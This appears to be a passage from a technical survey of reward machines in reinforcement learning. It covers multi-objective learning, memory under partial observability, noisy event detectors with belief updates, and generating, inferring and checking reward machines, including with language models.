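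### Several objectives at once

Some tasks have several rewards that a designer doesn't want to combine into one number. The aim is then to find the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) run one reward machine for each objective in parallel and apply CRM to the combined machine.

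The test environment is a 5 by 5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewards pressing A, B, B in that order, and the other rewards B, A, A. In one version, the agent can earn the reward for A, B, B only once but the reward for B, A, A repeatedly, so it has to decide how many times to complete B, A, A before it turns to A, B, B. Each number of completions gives a different point on the Pareto front.

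After 50,000 steps, agents without CRM had found only a couple of these points, while agents with CRM had found the whole front. The agents without CRM first discovered a policy that completed A, B, B early, and then kept improving it. Policies that postponed A, B, B received less training, so their estimated returns stayed lower and the algorithm discarded them as inferior.

When both sequences could repeat, agents without CRM ended with a higher score on one standard measure of the front. Aronis and colleagues attribute this to the tests stopping after 200 steps, when the CRM agents had planned for an endless task. CRM also took 1.6 to 4.6 times as long to run. Aronis and colleagues add that HRM and reward shaping do not extend naturally to several objectives.

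### A key, a door and intermediate rewards

CRM requires an off-policy method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, learns only from steps its current policy has just taken, so a designer cannot simply feed it counterfactual copies. With PPO, the reward machine can still give the agent the machine's state and rewards for progress.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, tested this in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees a 7-by-7-cell window and has to pick up a key and then open a door. The machine has three states: no key, key, and door open. Success earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. They trained five agents of each kind for 500,000 steps at each grid size.

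| Grid size | Reward, plain PPO | Reward, PPO with machine | Steps, plain PPO | Steps, PPO with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 238 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 121 | 21 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 143 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 182 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 589 | 23 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 926 | 27 |

The means and spreads for plain PPO fit an all-or-nothing pattern, with one successful run out of five at sizes 6 and 12, two at size 11, four at sizes 8 to 10, and all five at size 7. Every agent with the reward machine succeeded. The decline from size 10 to size 12 suggests that plain PPO does worse on larger grids, but there were only five runs per size, and the poor result on the smallest grid shows how much luck was involved. The machine adds both its state to the agent's input and a reward for the key, and the experiment did not test these separately,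 so it cannot show which of them helped.

Rewards for intermediate steps can trap an agent unless they cancel out, as in potential-based shaping. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues saw this in a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A and then to region B. Each step earned 1 at first, 2 once the cart had reached A, and 10 in B. Some agents stayed near A and collected 2 per step, totaling about 800 per episode instead of about 3,000. They added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side for 300 steps in a row. After that, all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

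### Choosing a method and reading its learning curve

If the environment is small enough for tables and the designer can supply the machine, a model-based method such as QR-Max is the best first choice. Its learning curve can stay low while the agent explores and then rise sharply once its visit counts are high enough, so a flat start doesn't mean the method has failed. If the curve never rises, the table may have too many states to learn in the available steps.

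CRM suits larger environments in which an agent pursuing one stage of the task often does something useful for another, as in the corridor, the office and the HalfCheetah laps. There are three ways it can go wrong:

- A curve that stays at zero suggests that no copy ever earns a reward. The designer can check this directly by counting the rewarded copies. If there are none, the agent needs better exploration or intermediate rewards.
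- A curve that levels off early at a low but positive reward suggests that the agent has found an easy reward and stopped looking, like the QRM agents in the maze.
- If plain Q-learning on pairs eventually does better than CRM, the environment probably behaves differently in different machine states, which makes some of the copies false.

For a long chain of subtasks with a reward only at the end, HRM is a better choice, provided that finishing each subtask quickly also helps with the next. Otherwise, HRM's reward rises fast during training and then levels off below the best possible. Lowering the exploration rate or training for longer will not help, because each option is trained to finish its own subtask quickly, even when that makes later subtasks harder. A designer can use HRM for a quick first solution and compare its final reward with that of a slower CRM run.

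Shaping is worth trying with tabular methods, but the designer should plot the original reward, not the shaped one. In the office task, an agent that wanders without coffee earns a shaped reward of 0.09 at every step, and one that immediately breaks a decoration averages 0.9 per step, so the shaped curve can look good even if the agent never delivers anything. With neural networks, it is safer to start without shaping.

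Plotting each training run separately helps with any method. In MiniGrid, an average reward of 0.77 came from four agents that had solved the task and a fifth that had learned nothing, but the same average could also come from every agent finishing slowly.

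## When the agent cannot see the machine state, or events are misread

The learning methods in the previous section assume that the agent knows the current machine state, but often it doesn't. A person may judge the results and give the reward without writing down a machine, so the agent has to remember enough of the history by itself. Or the agent may have a machine whose event detectors make mistakes, which can leave the machine in the wrong state.

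### How much the agent has to remember

Frame stacking, a common way to give an agent memory, feeds the agent's last k observations to the policy. In the corridor, no fixed k is always enough to reveal the machine state, because the agent can collect key A and then pace between cells 3 and 4 for more than k steps.

Adaptive Stacking, a method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, lets the agent choose what to forget. The agent has a memory with k slots. At each step, it picks an ordinary action and a slot to clear for the next observation, and it learns both choices from the same reward. In one test, the agent sees a red or green signal at the start of a T-shaped maze, walks down a long grey corridor and must turn in the direction the colour indicated. Frame stacking needs a window as long as the maze, but two slots are enough for an agent that keeps the colour and the current observation. After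 training in a maze of length 16, agents with two slots solved a maze of length one million every time, while agents that stacked 16 frames failed.

The theory behind the method uses a condition called value consistency. A memory is value-consistent for a policy if all histories that can leave the same contents in memory have the same expected return from then on. Nangue Tasse and colleagues judge that nearly all of the common memory benchmarks meet this condition, and name reward machines as the main case where it fails. Their three example tasks show why:

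- **Ordered keys.** Suppose the agent remembers only its last two cells, 4 and then 3. If it has both keys, a step left earns 1. If it merely turned around in cell 4 at the start, the same step earns 0, and its return from there is at most 0.43.
- **No revisits.** On the 2 by 2 grid, an agent that remembers only its current cell, d, cannot tell whether moving to c would break the rule.
- **Lava.** If the episode continues after contact, an agent that has touched lava can earn nothing more. Another agent in the same cell, with the same memory but no contact, can still earn 1.

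The convergence results depend on how the agent learns. For methods that learn from the returns of complete episodes, the theorem requires enough slots for some policy to be optimal, but not value consistency. It also assumes that the method finds the best policy for whatever memory it has. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that policies based on neural networks generally have only local optimality guarantees. Q-learning computes each estimate from other estimates, and its theorem requires value consistency as well as enough slots, so that theorem doesn't cover the three tasks above.

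The condition, read literally, fails even in the T-shaped maze, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues list as satisfying it. With γ = 0.9 and three grey cells, an agent that remembers "green" and sees grey has a return of 0.729, 0.81 or 0.9, depending on how far it has walked. The difference in returns does no harm, because the best move is the same in all three cells. The partial view of the stack in the pushdown maze was harmless for the same reason.

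### When forgetting is harmless

Nangue Tasse and colleagues similarly argue that, with reward machines, the failure can be benign if a few observations reveal the machine state, the agent learns to keep them, and any remaining confusion makes its estimates too low without changing which action looks best. In one supporting experiment, a robot-arm task that violates value consistency, agents with four slots did better than agents that stacked 50 frames. However, their main experiments don't include a task with a reward machine.

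The argument nearly fits the lava task. An agent that forgets a contact with the lava carries on as if it could still succeed, which does no harm if no further reward or penalty is possible. But forgotten contacts also lower the agent's value estimates, and this can affect other decisions. Suppose the agent can make its last, rewarded step from either of two cells, and 20% of its visits to the cell nearer the lava come after a contact, when the step earns nothing. Q-learning then values the step from that cell at 0.8 instead of 1. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers to reach the other cell even if this takes two extra moves, since 0.9² = 0.81 is still more than 0.8.

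In the corridor, remembering the last key touched looks like an ideal memory for the ordered-key task.

| Last key touched | Possible machine states, lenient machine | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| none | u₀ | left |
| A | u₁ | right |
| B | u₀ or u₂ | left in both |

If the agent never touches B first, the last key it touched determines the machine state, and following the table completes the task in nine moves. Remembering that key takes far less memory than remembering the whole episode, which is what Nangue Tasse and colleagues list for reward machines in general. The policy in the table also recovers if the agent touches B first. The agent goes left to key A, returns to key B and reaches the door on move 13.

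However, Q-learning doesn't find this policy. Suppose the agent explores by tossing a coin, as before. Half of its visits to cell 3 with B in memory then happen in state u₀, where a step onto the door earns nothing, and half in u₂, where it earns 1. Q-learning averages the two cases, and its estimate for that step settles at about 0.84. If the agent goes right from the start, it can reach cell 3 with B in memory in four moves, so the estimate for going right is 0.9⁴ × 0.84 = 0.55. If it goes left to fetch key A first, it needs eight moves to reach the same cell with the same memory, so the estimate for going left is only 0.9⁸ × 0.84 = 0.36.

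The trained agent therefore fetches key B first and walks to the door, where it gets no reward. It then steps back to cell 3, because the estimate there is still 0.84, and moves between cells 2 and 3 forever. The agent has enough memory to follow the best policy, but the confusion makes its estimates too high instead of too low. A method that compares the returns of complete episodes would avoid this mistake, because it would measure a return of 0.43 for going left first and 0.28 for going right first and then following the table.

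The strict machine removes the problem because touching B first ends the episode. B in memory therefore always means that the machine is in u₂, so the memory is value-consistent. Under the lenient machine, the agent could get the same result by not storing key B until it has stored key A, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that Q-learning will learn to do this.

### Rewards that teach the agent what to remember

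The agent may also fail to learn what to keep in memory because the reward gives it too little information. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen compared five neural networks with memory and one without. They trained each with PPO in three environments, with ten random seeds per combination. Some agents also received one of two exploration bonuses, which reward observations that are new within the episode.

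In the MysteryPath environment, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it went wrong. The table gives success rates for four versions of the reward. "Progress" adds 0.1 for each step forward along the path, and "known tiles" adds a small reward for re-entering tiles the agent has already visited. The last column's bonus is called E3B.

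| Network | Goal only | Progress | Known tiles | Goal only, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The progress reward more than quadrupled RetNet's success rate and roughly doubled GRU's. Equally frequent rewards for known tiles made every network worse, so frequent rewards alone were not enough. RetNet and GRU had almost the same success rate when only the goal earned a reward, but their rates differed widely once the reward depended on the path. Without memory, neither the progress reward nor the bonus helped.

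Malegaonkar and colleagues use a reward machine to explain the low scores. When only the goal earns a reward, a machine with one state can express the task, because the goal is visible and earns 1 whatever happened before. The machine therefore doesn't represent the path. Showing the agent the machine's state would not help, since the state never changes. A network trained on the reward also gets no direct feedback on whether it remembers the path.

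They also tried a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. This doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty. Yet without a bonus, every network's success rate fell to 0.00. The agents learned to stay on tiles they knew were safe until the episode ended after 128 steps. Either bonus brought the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between 0.55 and 0.59. So even a tiny penalty meant to discourage danger can stop exploration.

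A different environment needs much less memory. The agent must find an object near the start and later choose the matching branch of a junction, so it only has to remember one of two possibilities. With a narrow field of view and no bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded about half the time, which is no better than guessing. With the E3B bonus, their success rates rose to 0.92, 0.98 and 0.91. The networks could remember the object, but they hadn't learned to look for it without the bonus.

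### A missed lava contact and a false key

Giving the agent a machine doesn't solve the problem if the labelling function makes mistakes. In the corridor with lava in cell 6, the task is to visit both keys without touching lava. Suppose an agent walks through cells 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With correct labels, the machine enters its failure state on move 3. If the detector misses the lava, the machine stays in state B and gives a reward of 1 on move 8, for a return of 0.48 instead of 0. No later event can correct the error, because none shows that the agent touched the lava.

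Missed contacts also weaken penalties. In the earlier example with a risky route and a detour, the penalty had to exceed 2.99 before the agent chose the detour. If the detector misses one contact in ten and the agent can carry on after a missed contact, the penalty has to exceed 3.41.

A false detection can make the wrong behaviour earn a higher return than the right one. Suppose the agent in the ordered-key task steps left from cell 3 onto the door, and the detector wrongly reports key A. The machine moves to u₁. The agent then turns around, fetches key B and returns to the door, where the machine gives a reward of 1 on move 7. The return is 0.53, whereas actually collecting both keys would earn 0.43. An agent that sees the machine state will learn to turn back whenever this false detection occurs.

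The effect is different if a reliable supervisor gives the reward and only the agent's own copy of the machine is wrong. The agent then reaches the door with its machine in the success state but receives no reward. Training won't reward the mistake, but the agent can't tell from its machine what to do next.

### Keeping a probability for each machine state

Instead of committing to one machine state, the agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state. Let b(u) be the current belief and P(σ) the probability that σ is the true set of events at this step, given what the detectors report. The new belief in state u′ is

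b′(u′) = Σ P(σ) b(u),

where the sum covers every combination of u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′. In the corridor, suppose the machine is certainly in u₀ and a report of key A is correct with probability 0.65. The beliefs in u₀, u₁ and u₂ become 0.35, 0.65 and 0. If the agent then reaches key B without any doubt, they become 0.35, 0 and 0.65, because the lenient machine ignores key B in u₀.

A belief can lead to better decisions than the single most likely state. Suppose key A sometimes slips out of the robot's gripper. The robot has just moved from cell 1 to cell 2 and can't check whether it still has the key. Going back for the key always works and gives a return of 0.478 whether or not the robot had dropped it. If the robot goes straight on to key B, its return is 0.590 if it has key A. If it doesn't, it finds out at the door six moves later and has to start again, and its return is 0.254.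 Going on is therefore better only if the probability of having the key is above about 0.67. A robot that acts on the most likely state would go on at any probability above 0.5, so it would make the worse choice between 0.5 and about 0.67.

Parac and colleagues show how to calculate P(σ) with Bayes' rule. Take a coffee detector that fires on 99% of the steps where there is coffee and stays silent on 99% of the steps where there isn't. Only 2 of the 108 cells in the office grid contain coffee. If each cell is equally likely, a report of coffee is correct with probability

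0.99 × 2 / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

The other 35% of reports are false alarms from the many cells without coffee. If the same grid had a single lava cell, an equally good lava detector would be right in only 48% of its alarms. A program that accepts events only when their probability is above 0.5 would ignore all of these lava alarms. As the agent gets better at avoiding lava, real contacts become rarer and the share of alarms that are false rises further.

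Beliefs are less useful when the detector misses a contact. If it doesn't fire, the probability that the agent touched lava is only about 0.0001, so an agent that has just touched lava remains almost certain that it hasn't.

The update also mishandles repeated readings. In one of Parac and colleagues' examples, an agent stays in the coffee cell and receives the same report three times. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. If all three reports come from the same fault, the repeats add no information and the belief should stay at 0.65. If the detector's errors are independent, two reports should already raise it to 0.99. The update matches neither case, because it treats each step as a new chance for the event to occur.

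Parac and colleagues take the belief update from earlier work, including *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024). That paper also tests a recurrent network that estimates the belief from the whole sequence of readings. The network can learn how errors at different steps are related, but it needs correct labels during training.

### How well beliefs work in practice

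Parac and colleagues built Prob-IRM, a method that learns the machine from noisy labels while the agent trains. The agent's network receives the environment observation and the current belief. They compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives: a hand-written machine with the same belief update, a method that learns a machine but takes every detector reading as true, and a recurrent network without a machine.

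In the main tests, only the detectors for the first event of each task were noisy. Parac and colleagues described the noise by the probability that a report is correct, and tested values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Even 0.8 requires an accurate detector, because coffee is so rare in the office grid that a detector would need to be right about 99.5% of the time to reach it.

Prob-IRM solved two office tasks, delivering coffee and delivering both coffee and mail, at all three noise levels. It eventually performed about as well as the hand-written machine, but took longer to get there. On a harder task, visiting locations A, B, C and D in order, it did well at levels 1 and 0.9 but worse at 0.8. The method that treated its detectors' outputs as correct did well in the office without noise but much worse with noise. The recurrent network never solved the office tasks reliably, even with perfect labels.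 In the water world, Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at every noise level.

When reports were correct 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but performance started to fall at four locations and dropped sharply at five. If each of five reports is correct with probability 0.8, all five are correct only 33% of the time, so the method has few clean examples from which to learn the machine.

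Parac and colleagues also tested thresholds, which treat an event as certain once its probability is high enough. When reports were correct 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent learned nothing. Beliefs require no threshold, but when the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, small probabilities of success accumulated over many steps, and the program ended some episodes as if the task were over. This affected the hand-written machine more than the learned one, in which the probability happened to build up more slowly.

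The most realistic test replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Neither Prob-IRM nor the hand-written machine reached the best performance. F1 scores account for both missed and false detections, and a perfect detector scores 1. The classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.95 for mail to 0.59 for decorations, the event that the safety rule depends on.

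The method also assumes that the agent always knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. This is reasonable if a person supervises the robot, but it excludes cases like the missed lava contact, where nobody notices the failure.

### Learning the labels from the rewards

Sometimes the designer can write the machine but has no detectors. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco give the agent a machine that refers to a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava, but no information about what these look like. A neural network takes the agent's position or a 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs a probability for each of the four items and for an empty cell. The machine uses these to compute a probability for each of its states, and then predicts rewards from the state probabilities. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted rewards and those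 the agent received.

If only success is rewarded, failed episodes all earn 0, so they provide no feedback about the items. A successful episode reveals only that the last item completed the task, and several items could have done so. Umili and colleagues therefore use rewards that rise as the machine gets closer to success.

Rewards were scaled so that the best possible total was 100, and each method was trained five times per task. Agents with learned labels did almost as well as agents with correct labels when they received their position, and somewhat less well when they received images. Both did better than recurrent networks without a reward machine, which often settled on poor policies, especially in tasks that also required avoiding some items.

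The network can predict every reward correctly and still confuse the items. If the task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, swapping "pickaxe" and "door" never changes the reward. Umili and colleagues counted how many of the 3,125 possible assignments of the five labels fit every possible sequence. The average was 27.3 for tasks without forbidden items and 6 for tasks with them, including the correct assignment. The confusion is harmless while the agent keeps the same task, but it could be dangerous if a designer used the labels in a new reward machine. For example, a network that had swapped "lava" and "door" would send the agent into the lava when its next task was to reach the door.

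### Environments whose dynamics depend on history

Even a correct machine state may not be enough if past events also affect what the agent's actions do. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a building with a corridor and three rooms. One room contains a key, another is locked and contains a toilet, and the third contains a sofa. The agent earns a reward of 1 for sitting on the sofa after visiting the toilet. If it sits down earlier, the episode ends without a reward. The agent observes only which area it is in.

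The smallest reward machine for this task has two states, "toilet not visited" and "toilet visited". It predicts every reward correctly, but it doesn't record whether the agent has the key, because picking up the key earns no reward. An agent in the corridor that hasn't visited the toilet should fetch the key if it doesn't have it and go to the locked room if it does. The area and the machine state are the same in both cases, so a policy that picks one fixed action there either keeps returning to the key or keeps walking into the locked door.

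Wu and colleagues add a transition machine, an automaton that reads the same events as the reward machine but predicts the next observation instead of the reward. Its output function takes the transition machine's state, the current observation and the action. For this building it needs two states, "no key" and "key". It predicts that moving up from the corridor leads to the locked room in the "key" state and leaves the agent in the corridor in the "no key" state.

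The agent then acts on the observation o, the reward machine's state u and the transition machine's state q. If both machines predict correctly after every possible history, these triples form an MDP. The transition machine determines the next observation, that observation determines the next events, and the events update both machines. In the building, the agent can reach only three of the four combinations of u and q, because it cannot visit the toilet without first collecting the key.

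A larger reward machine could do the same job, with separate states for "no key", "key" and "toilet visited". Using two machines helps when a program has to infer them from recorded experience, because it can look for the smallest machine that explains the rewards and the smallest one that explains the observations. With only a reward machine, the smallest one that fits the rewards may leave out the key, so the program needs another criterion for deciding which extra states to keep.

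The method requires a deterministic environment in which every episode starts from the same state, so it doesn't cover a lock that sometimes sticks or a key that appears in a random room. The labels must also include the events that change the dynamics, such as picking up the key.

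## Generating or learning the machine, and checking it

A designer can obtain a reward machine without drawing it. A program can translate a formula into one exactly, but somebody still has to write the right formula. A language model can write one from a description of the task in ordinary language, but it may misinterpret the description. An algorithm can infer one from recorded behaviour without any description, but it recovers only what appears in that behaviour.

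### Translating a formula

In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common format for many formal languages, including temporal logic over finite runs, regular expressions and parts of Golog, a programming language for agents. A learning method for reward machines then works with all of these languages.

The translation first turns the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the event sequences that satisfy it, then adds rewards to the automaton's transitions.

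The formula F(A ∧ X F D) describes the task of reaching key A and later the door D. One way to build its automaton is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the run must still satisfy. Each distinct remaining requirement becomes a state.

| Still to satisfy | Events at this step | Remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| F(A ∧ X F D) | A | F D |
| F(A ∧ X F D) | not A | F(A ∧ X F D) |
| F D | D | nothing |
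| F D | not D | F D |
| nothing | anything | nothing |

The first row uses a simplification. After visiting key A, the agent could satisfy the formula by reaching the door, or by visiting key A again and then reaching the door. The second option also requires reaching the door, so F D covers both. A program that doesn't make such simplifications produces duplicate states.

The accepting state is "nothing", and the second step assigns the task's reward, say 1, to every transition into it. This includes the loop in the last row, so the agent would keep earning 1 at every step after reaching the door. With γ = 0.9, its return from that moment would be 10 instead of 1. The designer can prevent this by making the accepting state terminal. Camacho and colleagues instead add a condition to their office formula: once the agent has coffee, it may be in the office only at the last step of the run.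 With this condition, a longer run does not satisfy the formula.

Under the same rule, the agent also receives the reward for a safety formula at every step where the run so far satisfies it. A run satisfies G ¬lava from its first step until it touches lava, so a reward of 1 for this formula alone would give the agent 1 per step for standing still. The formula G F A, "always eventually A", also changes meaning on finite runs. Over an endless run it requires infinitely many visits to A, but a finite run satisfies it exactly when A is true at the last step. The machine therefore gives the reward for every step the agent spends at A.

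In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion states. Camacho and colleagues note that there are tools that work well in practice. The formula above needs only three states. If a designer attaches separate rewards to several formulas, the numbers of states multiply, so automata with 3, 4 and 5 states give a machine with at most 60.

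### Having a model write the machine

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, use large pretrained models to produce the whole specification, including the labelling function:

1. A generator model receives a description of the environment and the task, with an image, and writes a reward machine in a fixed text format.
2. A critic model compares the machine with a checklist and requests changes. The two repeat this for several rounds, and a person can take the critic's place.
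3. The generator writes a short Python function for each event, such as one that checks whether the agent is carrying a key.
4. Each machine state gets an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up a blue key".

The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction instead of the state's number. Similar stages of different tasks therefore look similar to the agent, so it can reuse what it has learned. The agent's reward is the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's.

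GPT-4o wrote the machines for most of the experiments. In three hard MiniGrid tasks, which involve keys, locked doors and obstacles, a deep Q-network with a generated machine came close to the maximum reward. A plain network, a network with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions directly all made no progress. In Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. PPO learned the whole sequence with a machine and hardly any of it without one. Simulated robot arms also succeeded more often with a machine in most tasks. Each result comes from only three training runs.

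Another experiment used XLand-MiniGrid, which generates large numbers of small grid tasks. A single agent trained on ten of these tasks kept a high success rate only if it had both the machine's rewards and the instructions. Without further training, an agent also solved a new task made of familiar subtasks.

The generated machines were not always usable as they came. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list seven groups of tasks, and a person had to step in for three:

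- In a task with a key and a locked door, the first machine had no transition for dropping the key.
- In a corridor with several rooms, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards.
- On the robot arm, the rewards led the agent to grasp the object and then leave it where it was, so a person rescaled them.

Language models wrote reward machines for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Nobody corrected the machines, and another language model graded them. By its grades, larger models wrote fully correct specifications more often. Some models were better at the machine's structure than at the code for its events. Such grading is weaker evidence than comparison with a known correct machine, since the grader can miss the same mistakes as the generator.

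Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *RM-VLM*. Their language model first lists the events needed for all the tasks in an environment. It then splits each task into independent subtasks and writes a small machine for each, and a program combines the machines. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, detects the events in pictures of the environment. This removes the need for code with access to the environment's internal state, but the labels are noisy and the agent has to keep a belief over machine states.

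Parac, Ardon and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B to generate ten machines for each of 12 tasks. They compared the sequences of up to 15 steps that each machine accepts with those that an expert's machine accepts. The sequences matched for 114 of the 120 machines. The other six machines were malformed, for example because the same events led from one state to two different next states. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines matched.

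Splitting the task made a large difference. When the model had to write the whole machine at once, only 87 of 120 machines were correct, even with the expert's events. It failed all ten times on each of three robot tasks whose steps can be done in several valid orders, such as opening a drawer and a window. A single machine for such a task has to cover every order, while the split version needs only one small machine for the drawer and another for the window.

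The agents trained with the expert's machines, so their success rates test the image labels and the learning method but not how well the machines were generated. The alternatives in the next table are imitation of the recorded behaviour and two methods in which a vision-language model judges the whole task. The table gives the range across the four tasks in each environment, using the best alternative for each task.

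| Environment | Best alternative | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with coloured shapes | 0.00 to 0.34 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Robot arm with drawer, window, locks and cube | 0.02 to 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 3D room with boxes and balls | 0.18 to 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.93 |

(One grid task repeats forever, so its score is the number of completed rounds relative to an agent with perfect labels.)

### Inferring the machine from data

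The smallest machine that explains the recorded rewards may leave out something the agent has to remember, as in the building with the key and the locked room. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. In their two-keys domain, the agent sees only the room it is in. It has to open two doors to reach coffee, each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. Both keys may be in the same room, which can be either of two, or there may be one in each. Reaching the coffee always earns 1, so a one-state machine explains every reward without recording where the keys are.

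They therefore searched for a machine that predicts which events can come next. For every machine state and current set of events, the algorithm lists the sets of events that followed in the recorded data. The penalty for each step is the logarithm of the length of its list. If the machine's state records a key's location and this shortens a list from four entries to two, the penalty for each such step falls from log 4 ≈ 1.39 to log 2 ≈ 0.69.

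The agent first collects data by acting at random for 200,000 steps. The search then starts from a random machine with at most ten states. At each step, it tries every change to a single transition and moves to the best-scoring machine it has not already used. Whenever something happens that should be impossible under the current machine, the algorithm searches again.

Agents with learned machines came close to the best possible reward in two other test environments. In the two-keys domain, an agent that also shared experience between machine states performed considerably better than one that did not. Three methods that used recurrent networks made little progress in any of the environments.

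The search takes into account only which events are possible, so it can miss information the agent needs to remember. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a world in which a force usually pulls the agent downwards until it presses a button. Pressing the button changes how likely each move is to succeed but not which events can follow, so a machine that records whether the button has been pressed scores no better than one that doesn't.

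The first-order machines in *FORM*, by Ardon and colleagues, need no extra states for extra checkpoints, so an algorithm has less to find. *FORM* learns the machine from the agent's runs, but like the 2019 search, it needs a labelling function.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents a way to infer a machine from an expert's behaviour without observing any rewards or machine states. Whenever the expert acts differently in the same cell after two event sequences, the algorithm adds the constraint that the sequences lead to different machine states. It represents each possible transition as a true-or-false variable, and a solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. The algorithm starts with one machine state and adds more until a solution exists. It then finds rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

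The method is guaranteed to work given the expert's behaviour after every history of up to |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a patrol of four rooms with 16 cells in total and four machine states, that is 256 steps, but six were enough in the experiment. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of the three states after the first.

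Even perfect data identify the machine only up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies behave identically after every history, so watching the expert cannot distinguish them. In one example, the expert must stack blocks in two arrangements, one after the other, while avoiding a third. It earns 1 at every step after success and 0 at every step after a violation. Its actions cannot change its reward in either case, so it acts at random in both. With four states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fit this behaviour, and so does one with three states. A designer who wants to read a safety rule off an inferred machine may therefore find that it uses the same state for success and failure.

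In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab and colleagues also remove the labels, so the algorithm has to work out which cells belong to the same event. In one task, a robot repeatedly carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point and must avoid a danger zone. The algorithm found 12 solutions, which differed from the true machine and labels only in their names. It recovered the danger zone here, probably because the task never ends, so there is no success state that looks like failure. In the patrol task, it found 36 solutions, again identical except for names.

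The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the histories. For the patrol task, using all histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million constraints and took up 24.8 gigabytes. A more selective version checks the expert's behaviour only on pairs of histories about which the remaining candidate machines disagree, ideally pairs that split the candidates evenly. It needed 292,000 constraints, 0.15 gigabytes and about half the time. Both versions assume that the expert is optimal and that the algorithm knows the exact probabilities of the expert's actions, neither of which would hold with a few demonstrations by a person.

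### Checking a finished machine

The critic in ARM-FM reads the machine to look for unreachable states, missing cases and rewards that an agent could exploit. A short program can instead do much of this checking exactly, whether a person, a model or an algorithm produced the machine.

The first check uses test traces, which are event sequences paired with the reward each should earn. Traces that should fail matter as much as traces that should succeed. In the corridor, the sequence A, B, D earns 1 under both the lenient machine and the strict one, which ends the task if the agent visits key B early. The shortest trace that distinguishes the two machines is B, A, B, D, which earns 1 under the lenient machine and 0 under the strict one.

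If a trusted machine exists, a program can completely check the new machine against it. If two machines with m and n states, including terminal ones, give different rewards on any trace, they do so on one of at most m + n − 1 steps. The lenient machine has four states and the strict one has five, so checking every trace of up to eight steps is enough. The designer should also replay recorded walks from the environment, because traces written by hand do not test the labelling function.

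The program finds unreachable states by starting at the initial state and following every transition. A similar search backwards from success finds the states from which the agent can no longer succeed. The failure state should be the only one. The Craftium machine that Creus Castanyer and colleagues print would not pass these checks. It declares the states u₀ to u₃, but its last transition leads to u₄. It also attaches the rewards for stone, iron and the diamond to a step from u₀ to u₁, which only wood can trigger, so read literally, it rewards only wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the program that ran the machine presumably matched rewards to events in some other way.

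Next, the program checks that every combination of events leads to exactly one next state. In ARM-FM's format, each state has an "else" row that covers all remaining cases, so every combination has a next state. But this row can hide an omission. In the machine without a transition for dropping the key, an agent that put the key down stayed in the state for having it. The designer therefore has to ask, for each state, what progress the agent could lose there.

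A machine can pass all these checks and still set a task that is impossible in a given level. For example, ARM-FM's machine for the corridor with several rooms leaves its first state only when the agent stands in a purple doorway without a key, so it would never give a reward in a level without a purple door. In a small environment, a program can search the product MDP from the starting pair to check whether success is reachable. In a larger one, a single successful walk is enough to show that the task is possible.

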